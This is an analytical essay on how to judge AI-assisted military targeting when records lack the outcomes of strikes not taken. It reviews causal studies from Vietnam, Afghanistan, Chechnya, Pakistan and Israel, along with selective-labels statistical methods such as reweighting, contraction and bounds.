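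Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms were involved whenever civilians are harmed, even if the software only supported a human decision. This would help investigators of a particular death. But comparing strikes with and without AI also requires records of strikes that harmed no civilians, and a list of harmful strikes alone could mislead. Suppose 160 of 200 strikes use AI, and civilians are harmed in 30 of those 160 and in 10 of the other 40. AI would appear in three-quarters of the harmful strikes on the list, even though the rate of harm was lower with AI (19 percent) than without it (25 percent).

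A complete log seems feasible because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already attaches a standard disclosure to intelligence products made with AI, which staff could copy into the strike record. They would also need to record what the software did, not just whether it was used, because it might have spotted the car, matched it to a suspect, chosen the bomb or done none of these.

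## What happened where bombing was withheld

In a few wars, armed forces have spared some places, or struck them less, for reasons almost unrelated to what would have happened there. Researchers can compare those places with similar ones that were struck to estimate the average outcome without a strike, which strike records leave out. The best example comes from Vietnam, where American planners decided where to bomb with the help of a computer that rounded its results to whole numbers.

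### Rounded scores in Vietnam

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System to track security in the countryside. At first, American district advisers used their own judgment to grade each hamlet from A to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades didn't always match real conditions, so the United States hired a defense consulting firm to design a more objective measure. From July 1969, advisers answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet. A mainframe computer turned the answers into a security score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure).

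*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes how the computer did this. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it first treated the five grades as equally likely, then updated those probabilities with Bayes' rule, using tables of how often a hamlet of each grade would give each answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of A hamlets would report no guerrillas that month, as would 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of B, C, D and E hamlets. A hamlet that reports none then has a 36 percent chance of being an A, and chances of 28, 20, 12 and 4 percent of being a B, C, D or E. If an A counts as 5 points and an E as 1, the hamlet's expected score is 3.8, which the computer would round to 4. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single whole number.

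The tables were partly guesswork. For one group of questions, the designers told field officers that they would help design "a Bayesian processor" and surveyed them for estimates. The estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Slightly different guesses would have moved many hamlets near a rounding threshold to the other side of it.

Planners saw only each hamlet's final figure, rounded to a whole number. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded figures, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them from tables they found in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The advisers' answers were on data tapes that survived because lawyers had subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM.

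Two hamlets might both have 4.7 on one group of questions, while on a second group one has 4.49 and the other 4.5. If the score used only these two groups, the first hamlet would get a 4 and the second a 5, although there is no real difference between them. Planners also considered enemy movements, the safety of friendly troops and other factors, but the score still affected where the bombs fell. In the quarter after the computer issued a score, the share of months in which aircraft or artillery hit near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above, compared with an average of 28 percent.

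The hamlets just above the thresholds therefore show roughly what would have happened to those just below if planners had bombed them less. They give an average for the missing Y(wait), the outcome without a strike, in places that were real candidates for bombing. Comparing all bombed hamlets with all unbombed ones would not do this, because planners tended to bomb where the insurgency was already strong.

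### Guerrillas, cadres and taxes

Rounding changed the amount of bombing only slightly, so Dell and Querubin scaled up the differences they found. From the time of the score until the American withdrawal, the share of months under fire was about 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. Their estimates imply that a guerrilla squad was also active in those villages about 4.5 points more often. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that each extra point of bombing raised the chance of an active squad by about one point. The average hamlet came under fire in 26 percent of months, so average bombing, compared with none, raised that chance by an estimated 27 points.

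The table gives this and other results from about 12,200 hamlets. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 | 4 to 26 |
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 | 5 to 49 |
| Viet Cong political cadres active | 25% | +25 | 6 to 45 |
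| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to 18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |

All of these results count against the bombing, but the ranges are wide, and the one for attacks just includes zero. The result for guerrilla squads is especially informative. The squads were part-time fighters from the village itself, so they would not have become more common if bombing had only caused the Viet Cong to move troops around.

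The military's count of enemy dead also rose with bombing. That count was unreliable and mixed civilians with fighters, but parts of the armed forces treated it as an important measure of success. A model trained to predict enemy deaths would have rated bombing a hamlet as effective, even though one trained on the guerrilla squads would have rated it a failure.

The comparison would be misleading if hamlets on the two sides of a threshold already differed in other ways. Dell and Querubin found that both groups had earlier seen similar levels of bombing and Viet Cong attacks. The system's pilot year, 1969, provided a further test because the computer calculated scores but nobody circulated them. Hamlets just below a threshold did not receive more bombing afterwards, as they should have if some hidden difference attracted bombs. The thresholds also made no immediate difference to ground operations,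 naval attacks or development teams, so the later differences probably came from the bombing.

Other records broadly agree with the advisers' reports on the guerrillas. This is a useful check, because the advisers might have exaggerated the trouble in bombed hamlets to justify the strikes, or played it down to make the strikes look successful. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism. According to military records, American battalions operated more often near the more heavily bombed hamlets over the rest of the war, as they would if security there had got worse.

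### How bombing led to more bombing

The security score was partly a measure of damage that earlier bombing had done. Dell and Querubin's results show how this created a loop:

1. At the end of a quarter, the computer rounds a hamlet's result down instead of up.
2. Planners see the lower score and send more strikes there in the next quarter.
3. Security gets worse during that quarter. Average bombing, compared with none, lowers the chance that the hamlet belongs to the safer of two statistical classes by 19 percentage points.
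4. Advisers report the deterioration in their answers, the computer produces a lower score, and further bombing becomes more likely.

The effect of an accident of rounding persisted even though the computer rescored hamlets every quarter, which should have erased it within a few months. The gap in bombing was 5.4 points in the first quarter and still averaged 4.4 points over the whole period until withdrawal. Ensign and colleagues had to simulate their police patrols, but this feedback loop appears in data from a real war.

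The loop arose because planners treated a low score as a reason to bomb. The score estimated how insecure a hamlet was, and nobody had checked whether bombing made insecure hamlets safer. Retraining played no part, because the system never learned from the results of strikes. The designers changed how the computer combined the groups of questions between 1970 and 1971, but they kept the same probability tables. Missing data on spared hamlets didn't cause the loop either, since advisers filled in the same questionnaire whether or not a hamlet had been bombed.

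Like the loop in police patrols, this one probably did more to keep bombing in the same places than to increase the total. Most strikes were planned in advance under a quota for each military region. The average share of months in which hamlets came under fire fell from 36 percent before the scores in the study to 26 percent afterwards.

The military had most of the data needed to discover this at the time. Robert Komer, who had directed the agency that collected the answers, wrote in 1970 that it might fall to academics to make full use of them. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas used them in 2011 and found that hamlets bombed in September 1969 had more insurgent activity over the following months. To separate the effect of bombing from its causes, they used insurgent activity in July and August to predict where the bombs would fall. Dell and Querubin object that earlier insurgent activity may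 lead to later activity with or without bombs. The rounding of a score should affect the insurgency only through how planners used the score.

### Hamlets the computer could not save

If planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whichever side of a threshold the hamlet's score fell on, so such hamlets do not influence the estimates. The results apply to borderline cases, where a small change in a summary score could alter the decision. Dell and Querubin say such strikes are most likely when an air war speeds up but the supply of intelligence doesn't keep pace.

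The war in Vietnam was very different from the 2026 campaign against Iran, although this finding resembles the criticism of that campaign. A common American bomber in Vietnam could be expected to put only half its bombs within 447 feet of the target, and many aircraft dropped napalm or cluster bombs near villages. Guided weapons aimed at a state's missile sites might have different effects. Within Vietnam, about four-fifths of the hamlets in the study were near the two highest thresholds, so the results are weaker evidence about the most insecure places. The advisers also had no answers for hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled outright, which were about 3 percent of the monthly entries.

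Dell and Querubin also compared the Marines' approach with the Army's. The Marines, who commanded the northernmost military region, put small units into villages and helped provide schools and clinics, while the Army in the next region relied on heavy firepower. Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary, those on the Marines' side had fewer armed Viet Cong and fewer attacks, although political cadres were about as active on both sides. In a wider area, people on the Marines' side were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans.

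This comes closer to comparing a strike with a real alternative than the comparison of more bombing with less does. But the two services also differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed with combat units. The Marines' side had somewhat less bombing, and that difference could be due to chance. The comparison also can't show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of a village altogether.

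### Jets that dropped no bombs

In the working paper *Bombing to Lose?*, political scientist Jason Lyall used declassified Air Force records of nearly 23,000 airstrikes and shows of force in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2011. In a show of force, a jet flies low over an area to intimidate people but doesn't attack. Lyall matched places that aircraft visited with similar places that they didn't, and compared insurgent attacks afterwards. For at least 90 days after airstrikes, insurgents attacked more often in the bombed places than in the matched ones. They also attacked more often after shows of force.

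Shows of force kill no civilians and destroy no homes, so the increase in attacks after them needs another explanation. Lyall argues that insurgents attack after air operations to protect their reputation for resolve among local people, and he finds that civilian casualties explain little of the response to airstrikes. The increase could also reflect where aircraft are sent, which is often where ground troops are already in trouble. If the matching missed some signs of that trouble, attacks would be more common after a show of force even if it had no effect. Rounding in Vietnam protects against this kind of error better than matching does, because researchers can match only on what somebody recorded.

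Lyall's results also show why a database needs to record which alternative to a strike the commander chose. Suppose each place would have 10 attacks in the following month if no aircraft came, 12 after a show of force and 13 after an airstrike. The airstrike adds three attacks compared with leaving the place alone, but only one compared with a show of force. If half the unbombed places had shows of force and the database labels all of them "no strike", their average is 11 attacks and the airstrike appears to add two, which is wrong for both comparisons.

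Other research on Afghanistan gives civilian deaths a larger role. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro, 2010) found that civilian casualties caused by counterinsurgent forces in Afghanistan were associated with more insurgent violence over the next six weeks to six months, but found no such pattern in Iraq. The disagreement with Lyall may be smaller than it looks, since he compared places with and without air operations, while Condra and colleagues studied what follows when forces kill civilians by any means. In a 2013 survey experiment, Lyall, Blair and Imai found that Afghans harmed by foreign-backed forces became more supportive of the Taliban, though a change in loyalties need not produce more attacks within 90 days.

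### Falling violence in Chechnya and Pakistan

Lyall reached the opposite conclusion about an earlier war. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), he compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages it didn't shell. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Lyall argued that the choice of villages was close to random because Russian policy was to fire at random intervals and the soldiers were often drunk.

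If he is right about the randomness, the study is a serious counterexample to the idea that violence against civilians always backfires. It doesn't show that shelling made anyone safer, because it measured insurgent attacks and not the total number of people killed. It also doesn't show why attacks fell. Insurgents may have lost the means to fight, residents may have pressed them to stop, or the people who would have helped them may have left.

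American troops in Vietnam used artillery in a similar way, firing at regular intervals into areas that might contain the enemy. Dell and Querubin cite the military historian Austin Long, who found that such fire accounted for 88 percent of the Army's rounds in the districts he examined. When Dell and Querubin compared the two sides of the regional boundary, they found more attacks on the side that relied on heavy firepower. The two studies found opposite results for fairly similar tactics, so a model trained on data from one war could produce bad recommendations in the other.

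Studies of American drone strikes in Pakistan provide further evidence that strikes can reduce violence. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) examined strikes from 2007 to 2011 in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. The strikes were associated with fewer terrorist attacks, fewer deaths from those attacks and fewer attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often suspected of working with their enemies. Violence also fell slightly in neighboring areas, which is evidence that militants had not simply moved there.

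Johnston and Sarbahi's design assumes that the exact week of a strike was close to random, for example because bad weather could delay it. This makes the comparison more convincing but limits it to short periods. They say that their results give no basis for concluding that the effects lasted beyond the week of the strike. If militants planned 10 attacks a week and made 8 in the week of a strike, the strike might have prevented two attacks or only postponed them. The available data also couldn't show whether strikes helped militant groups to recruit, which is a main argument of the program's critics. Any effect of that recruitment would probably take longer than a week to appear.

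Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the program over a longer period, comparing parts of the tribal areas where Pakistan let American drones fly with parts where it did not, as the permissions changed. The program was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had seen about 21 a month in the year before. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the whole drop. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear, because insurgents who expected a strike moved and communicated less and trusted one another less.

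This finding creates a problem for any system that assigns each strike its own outcome. If a drone kills one commander and ten others go into hiding, attacks may become less frequent where the ten were living, even though no strike hit those places. Records from those places would make waiting look effective, but waiting might work much less well if the drones left. Potential-outcomes notation is based on the assumption that such spillovers don't occur. Researchers could still estimate the program's overall effect, but they couldn't divide it fairly among individual strikes.

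### When a missile misses a leader

Some researchers compare successful strikes on leaders with failed ones. An air force chooses which leader to target, but whether he survives can depend on luck, such as when he happens to leave a building. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, made this comparison for drone strikes in Pakistan. She used accounts of about 379 strikes between 2004 and 2015, 137 of which targeted an individual leader, according to Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*.

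Rigterink compared how each group's attacks changed after a strike killed its leader with how they changed after a strike missed. Groups that lost a leader made more attacks. In three of the six months after the strike, the increase was statistically significant and ranged from 47.7 to 70.3 percent. Attacks on civilians and attacks that no group claimed rose especially. Groups also became more likely to fight among themselves. Rigterink attributes these changes to new leaders having less control over their men, who often want more violence than the leaders do.

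These results don't necessarily contradict the studies that found less violence. Johnston and Sarbahi counted attacks in the tribal areas during the week of a strike, while Rigterink counted a group's attacks anywhere in the world over six months. A leader's death could disrupt local attacks for a week and still lead to more attacks elsewhere over the following months.

The main limit of this design is that a missed strike can also affect later violence, because the missile may kill other people and the leader learns that someone knows where he is. Suppose a group makes 8 attacks in the month after a miss and 12 in the month after a strike kills its leader, 50 percent more. If the group would have made 14 attacks with no strike, the strike that killed the leader reduced violence, but if it would have made 7, even the miss increased it. Comparing hits with misses can't distinguish these two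 situations, so it doesn't show whether the air force should have fired.

Earlier studies of this kind had conflicting results. Rigterink lists Johnston (2012) and Jaeger and Paserman (2009) among those that found targeted killing reduced the number or intensity of attacks, and Abrahms and Mierau (2017) among those that found no effect or a harmful one. She argues that their data lacked variation across groups or over time. In her own data, the chance of a hit changed considerably over the years. If drones became more accurate just as a war was getting worse, a simple comparison would make the hits appear to cause violence that would have happened anyway.

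### Arrests and killings in Israel

A commander who could capture a suspect needs to know what happens after arrests as well as after killings. *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* (Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) tried to estimate this with a model in which the rate of suicide bombings depends on the number of people available to plan and carry them out. Arrests and killings both reduce that number, but either may also prompt others to join. In the model fitted to Israeli data from the second intifada, killings of suspects appeared to attract enough recruits to increase bombings. Preventive arrests appeared to be more responsible than killings for the decline that began in 2002.

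This is one of the few studies to directly compare killing with capture, but its design is weaker than the others'. It follows a single series of attacks in one country and has no comparison group of similar places or suspects. Israel also began building its barrier in the West Bank in 2002, which could have reduced bombings during the same period. As with the raids in Operation Haymaker, the military may have tried to capture only the people it could easily reach.

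Arresting a leader can also lead to more attacks, as Rigterink found for killings. She cites a case study by Price in which imprisoning a Hamas leader removed a check on who could carry out suicide bombings, and more attacks followed. Capturing a leader who had been restraining his men removes him from command just as killing him does. The main advantages of capture may then be that he can give information to interrogators and that it avoids the anger his death would have caused.

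### Why an average does not settle a case

These studies show that strikes can either increase or reduce later violence. The evidence from Vietnam is the most convincing, because rounding was nearly random and the pilot year offered a way to check the method. There, adding strikes near people's homes based on thin intelligence made the insurgency stronger on average. The evidence that drones reduced violence in Pakistan is also substantial, at least for a program that militants feared and in the areas where it operated. Designers therefore have no good reason to set the value of waiting at zero for every war, and they can't safely apply a value estimated in one war to another.

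Even a perfect estimate of bombing's average effect would not show how it affected an individual hamlet. Suppose 30 of every 100 unbombed hamlets have a guerrilla squad, and 57 of every 100 similar hamlets have one if planners bomb them. The difference is 27, as in Vietnam. Bombing might have created squads in 27 hamlets and made no difference in the other 73, or it might have created squads in 57 hamlets and eliminated them in 30.

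| What would happen in the hamlet | Fewest hamlets affected | Most hamlets affected |
|---|---|---|
| Squad with or without bombing | 30 | 0 |
| Squad only if bombed | 27 | 57 |
| Squad only if not bombed | 0 | 30 |
| No squad either way | 43 | 13 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

Both columns produce the same data, with squads in 30 percent of unbombed hamlets and 57 percent of bombed ones. A larger study would make those percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which column is closer to the truth, because nobody can observe the same hamlet both bombed and spared. Bombing never gets rid of a squad in the first column, but it does in nearly a third of hamlets in the second, and a commander who could recognize those hamlets would have good reason to bomb only them.

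Researchers can sometimes narrow the possibilities by looking at smaller groups. If unbombed hamlets near a main road never had a squad, for example, bombing couldn't have eliminated one there. But a commander may know something about a hamlet that none of the 169 questions covered, such as that its guerrilla leader is about to defect. He couldn't tell from an average over hundreds of hamlets with the same score how much this should change his plans.

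## The case that statistics can fill the gap

Accidents like the rounding of hamlet scores are rare, so most armed forces have only their ordinary records. Statisticians can correct such records for missing labels in several ways, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing outcomes. Assumptions that are reasonable for bail or loans are often doubtful for air strikes.

### Reweighting the cases that have labels

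Reweighting gives a labeled case more influence when cases of its kind are rarely labeled. Suppose an air force suspects that 100 sites in open country and 100 in towns store rockets. It strikes 80 of the rural sites and finds that 72 are real, but strikes only 20 of the urban ones and finds that 8 are real. Overall, 80 percent of its strikes hit real threats, but that figure mostly reflects the rural sites. To estimate the rate for all 200 sites, an analyst weights each strike by 1 divided by the chance that the force strikes a site of that kind. A rural strike then counts as 1.25 cases and an urban one as 5, and the estimate falls to (72 × 1.25 + 8 × 5) / 200, or 65 percent.

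*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* relies on this kind of weighting for its exact results. Those results require overlap as well as labels that are missing at random among cases with the same file. If the force had never struck in towns, it would have no urban strikes to count more heavily. If it struck one urban site in a hundred, a single result would stand for a hundred sites. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew.

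In the earlier example of 1,000 identical database entries, reweighting changes nothing. The force struck 400 of the 1,000 sites, so each strike counts as 2.5 cases, and the estimate is 360 × 2.5 / 1,000, still 90 percent. Adding the analysts' corroboration to the database would solve that problem but leave no overlap between struck and unstruck sites, because the force struck every corroborated site and none of the others. A force with good files and consistent rules will often have this problem. Reweighting works better when decisions are partly arbitrary, for example when clouds ground the aircraft on some days. But clouds only make the struck targets representative of the approved ones, and the record still has no labels for targets that nobody approved.

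Researchers have applied a related method, developed by Papadogeorgou and colleagues, to real air strikes in Iraq. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) describes how the method treats the whole map of strikes in each period as one treatment. The method then estimates how many later events, such as insurgent attacks, would occur in an area under a different pattern of strikes. Because it considers all the strikes together, it can handle effects that spread over kilometers, which a site-by-site comparison can't. It needs a correct model of where strikes fall and a count of events across the whole region, including places that weren't bombed. A strike record doesn't contain that count, although a separate log of attacks might.

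In Vietnam, the lack of overlap came from the hamlet scores. The computer always gave the same score to the same inputs, so nobody could compare similar regions with different scores. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* examines whether the military could still have learned a better formula from data available in January 1970. The study covers 1,954 regions, of which commanders had targeted 1,024 in the previous quarter. Its statistical model extrapolates to scores that a region never received, and the researchers limited the estimated risk that a new formula would leave some groups of regions worse off. The formulas they learned rated most regions as more secure and relied less on military factors. Low scores attracted bombs, so using these formulas would probably have reduced the bombing. But the data included outcomes for unbombed regions, and the researchers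 could have learned much less from the 1,024 targeted regions alone.

### Contraction and the New York bail judges

Contraction, the method proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, tests a model on the cases of the decision-maker who produced the most labels. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Find the most lenient judge. She releases 90 of her 100 defendants, and 18 of them flee.
2. Use a model trained on other cases to rank those 90 by risk.
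3. Jail the riskiest until the number released matches a stricter judge's. He releases 70 of 100, so the model jails 20 more people.
4. Count the failures that remain. If 9 of those 20 had fled, 9 are left, compared with 12 among the defendants the stricter judge released.

The model has then done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. Nobody had to guess an outcome, because the court saw what all 90 released defendants did and a jailed defendant can't flee. The comparison assumes that the two judges saw similar defendants, and it can't test a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

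*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to New York City, using data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Cases went to whichever judge was working that day, so assignment was close to random. Judges released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants the model ranked riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear in court. Stricter judges had a jailing rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges, and 18.7 percent fewer failures to appear. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with a jailing rate only 6.3 points higher.

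The study's best-known results need a further assumption. In a simulation, the model produced 24.7 percent fewer failures to appear at the judges' release rate, or jailed 41.8 percent fewer people with no more failures to appear. Both results involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. The results were broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have known.

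Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether the judges' unrecorded information helped them. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and releasing defendants in the order it gave worked better than the judges' actual choices. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps their mood or a defendant's appearance, did more harm than good. If the same were true of targeting staff, a model trained on strikes would make smaller errors. But an informant's report about a building is probably more informative than a judge's impression of a defendant, and finding out would require a similar test on targeting decisions.

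### Contraction applied to strikes

The officer who strikes the most is the equivalent of the lenient judge. Suppose Officers A and B receive similar lists of 100 suspected sites. A strikes 90 and B strikes 60. A model ranks the 90 sites that A struck and withholds strikes on the 30 least promising.

| | Strikes | Real threats hit | Harmless sites hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 90 | 63 | 27 |
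| Officer B | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| A's strikes after the model withholds 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

With as many strikes as B, the model hits five more real threats and five fewer harmless sites. This is good evidence that it chooses targets better than B does, at least if one real threat is much like another. (If the model tended to withhold strikes on the crews that were about to fire, its extra hits would be worth less than they seem.)

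The comparison can't show whether 60 strikes are better than 90. The model spares 17 harmless sites that A hit, but it also leaves 13 real threats in place. In the bail study, the researchers knew what would follow each extra decision to jail a defendant, but A's record doesn't show what the 13 threats would have done if A had spared them.

A force could run even this limited test only if its officers get similar lists of targets and its damage assessments distinguish harmless sites from real threats. Officers who rotate through shifts in one operations center might get similar lists, but commanders of different districts would not. Under a rule like the one in Operation Haymaker, which counted the unidentified dead as enemies, nearly every strike would look like a success and the model would have almost no recorded mistakes to learn from. If both conditions hold, contraction could help to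 answer the worry that a system strikes too often, because it can test any rule that calls for fewer strikes than the busiest officer orders, though not one that calls for more.

### How far the missing labels could move the answer

An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can still calculate a range for the true share of threats. In the 1,000-case example, the force found 360 real threats, and the 600 sites without labels might all be harmless or all be real threats, so the share is between 36 and 96 percent. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from 1989 onward. The bounds require correct labels but no assumptions about how the force chose its targets. Their width equals the share of cases without labels, so a list ten times as long would give an equally wide range if the force still struck 40 percent of it.

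Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, treat these bounds as one extreme and reweighting's assumption as the other. They write the rate among all cases with recorded features X as

P(Y = 1 | X) = μ₁(X) + π₀(X) × δ(X)

where μ₁ is the rate among labeled cases, π₀ is the share of cases without labels, and δ is the rate among unlabeled cases minus the rate among labeled ones. For the rocket stores this is 0.9 + 0.6δ. Reweighting assumes that δ is zero, which gives 90 percent. The true δ is −0.6, which gives 54 percent. The analyst can't observe δ but may be able to put limits on it, and the paper describes several ways to do so.

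One way to get a range is to assume that the missing rate is within some multiple of the observed one. Another is to use a proxy, a related outcome that is available for everyone. A bank might use credit card defaults to judge people it refused a mortgage. For the rocket stores, a second team could study photographs of all 1,000 sites taken before any strike. Suppose the team's verdicts match what soldiers found at 90 percent of the struck sites, and it flags a quarter of the others. If it is equally accurate at those, between 15 and 35 percent of them are real threats. Differences between decision-makers can also give a range, as in contraction. Suppose another officer, with a similar list of 1,000, struck 800 sites and found 500 real threats. His list then contains between 500 and 700 real threats, and the original list should too.

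| Assumption | Range for the share of real threats |
|---|---|
| None, apart from correct labels | 36% to 96% |
| Unstruck sites are between half as likely and just as likely as struck ones to be real | 63% to 90% |
| The photograph team is equally accurate at struck and unstruck sites | 45% to 57% |
| The other officer's list is similar | 50% to 70% |
| The recorded features explain everything (reweighting) | 90% |

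The true share of 54 percent lies outside the range in the second row. That range assumes unstruck sites are at least half as likely as struck ones to be real, but in the example they are only a third as likely. The assumption made the range narrower but wrong, and the strike record contains no sign of the mistake.

With enough decision-makers, researchers can try to estimate a single figure. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the near-random assignment of New York judges to correct for missing outcomes, and found that the corrected algorithms predicted outcomes more accurately. Rambachan and colleagues describe this approach as extrapolating across judges. A crude version for the two lists of rocket stores would draw a line from 360 threats in 400 strikes through 500 in 800, which reaches 570 at 1,000. The true figure is 540; the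 line overshoots it because the last 200 sites contain fewer threats than the line predicts.

Rambachan and colleagues tested their bounds on 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2 percent of those loans defaulted within five months. If unfunded applicants were as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features, a standard credit score would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If unfunded applicants might be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the figure could be anywhere from 57.5 to 70.5 percent. When the researchers allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default, and assumed that the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, their cautious score reversed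 the standard score's decision on 10.1 percent of applications.

They also calculated how large the hidden difference would have to be to overturn a finding. Among funded loans, the standard score's average squared error was 24 percent larger for applicants with below-median incomes. That gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Someone who knows the bank's customers can judge whether this is plausible.

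These ranges are fairly narrow partly because defaults are rare. Doubling a 2 percent rate adds only two percentage points, but halving the 90 percent rate for rocket stores removes 45. The method also assumes that the buildings struck include some of each kind being estimated. If nobody has ever struck a given kind of building, there is no observed rate to multiply, and the range is zero to 100 percent without another source of information.

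Wide bounds can still rule out a bad policy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* proves, for particular measures of accuracy and fairness, that researchers can sometimes construct a replacement for an existing algorithm that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. In a simpler hypothetical case from targeting, a force has struck 90 of 100 buildings with radio masts and found that 80 of those 90 were harmless. Even if the ten remaining buildings are all real threats, only 20 of the 100 are. On the earlier scoring, with +1 for striking a real threat and −3 for striking a harmless site, three in four strikes must hit real threats for a rule to break even, so a rule of striking every such building would score below zero.

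### Training against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues use such ranges when they train a model. A lender's accepted applicants count in the usual way. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment, and training penalizes the model roughly as if the true chance were whichever of the two makes its prediction look worse. A confident prediction about a rejected applicant then brings a large penalty, because it might be badly wrong, so the model learns to make less confident predictions about these applicants.

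If the lender knows nothing about a rejected applicant, the chance of repayment could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent. The lender can narrow that range by assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates, with a constant, L, limiting how fast the chance of repayment can change as an applicant's features change. Suppose L is 0.15 and 70 percent of a group of similar accepted applicants repay. A rejected applicant two units away from them has a chance between 40 and 100 percent. In the lending simulation, where the researchers knew the true L, the average range for rejected applicants shrank to about 16 to 24 percent. Setting L 50 percent too high or too low hardly changed the model's performance.

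In practice the lender needs a value for L, and Valdrighi and colleagues point out that it can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A bank can afford a few bad loans for this purpose, but, as with apple tasting, an armed force can't lawfully experiment this way. The assumption that similar sites carry similar risks is also doubtful in targeting. The school in Minab was listed in the official database as a naval facility, so its recorded features were very close to those of a military target.

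Assuming the worst also doesn't necessarily lead to restraint. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use bounds to choose the option with the least bad worst case, and the choice depends on the penalty someone assigns to each bad outcome. For an unstruck site suspected of storing rockets, the worst result of a strike is hitting a harmless site, which scores −3. The worst result of waiting is failing to prevent an attack. If that scores −1, the cautious choice is to wait. If a commander sets it at −5, the cautious choice is to strike all 600 unstruck sites, of which 420 are harmless.

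### Expert agreement as a substitute label

Where no outcomes exist, a model could learn from what experts consistently decided. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes using experts' decisions as labels in cases where the experts agree, and using observed outcomes in all other cases. Organizations usually record only one expert's decision per case, so the researchers have to infer agreement. They train a model to predict the decisions, then estimate how much each of its confident predictions depends on any one expert's past cases. If a prediction draws on the decisions of many experts, they treat it as a consensus.

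The method helps where overlap fails, as when every hotline worker screens out a certain kind of call. Those calls have no outcomes, but the workers' shared decision can serve as the label. By inference, if no officer had ever approved a strike on a building with a playground, a "do not strike" label would keep a model from treating it like the warehouses the force had bombed. The method would not help with the 1,000 rocket stores. The force struck 40 percent of those identical entries, so there is no consensus to learn from, and the model would again rely on the outcomes, with their 90 percent figure.

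Experts can also agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice. The paper acknowledges that the data alone can't show whether experts who agree are right. It suggests checking whether the inferred decisions treat demographic groups differently, but warns that this check is not conclusive. The danger seems greater in an armed force, where officers learn the same doctrine and read the same files. A method based on consistency could treat the repeated reviews of the Minab entry as independent confirmation, even if every reviewer had relied on the same old information. A consensus is also only a judgment about what to do, unlike the doctors' estimates of how individual cardiac patients would have fared.

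### Heart disease that the model cannot see

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* how missing information can reverse a model's ranking. They studied models meant to detect dangerous heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A definite diagnosis requires catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries, so the labels cover only the patients doctors chose to test.

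Three models trained on tested patients from one hospital did well on other tested patients. Given a random patient who needed a blocked artery reopened or bypassed and a random patient who didn't, they ranked the first higher 74 to 77 percent of the time. For untested patients, the researchers checked who died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days. The models ranked patients who did above patients who didn't only 38 to 48 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Such events are an imperfect sign of missed heart disease, but the models also did worse than guessing when the researchers counted only deaths.

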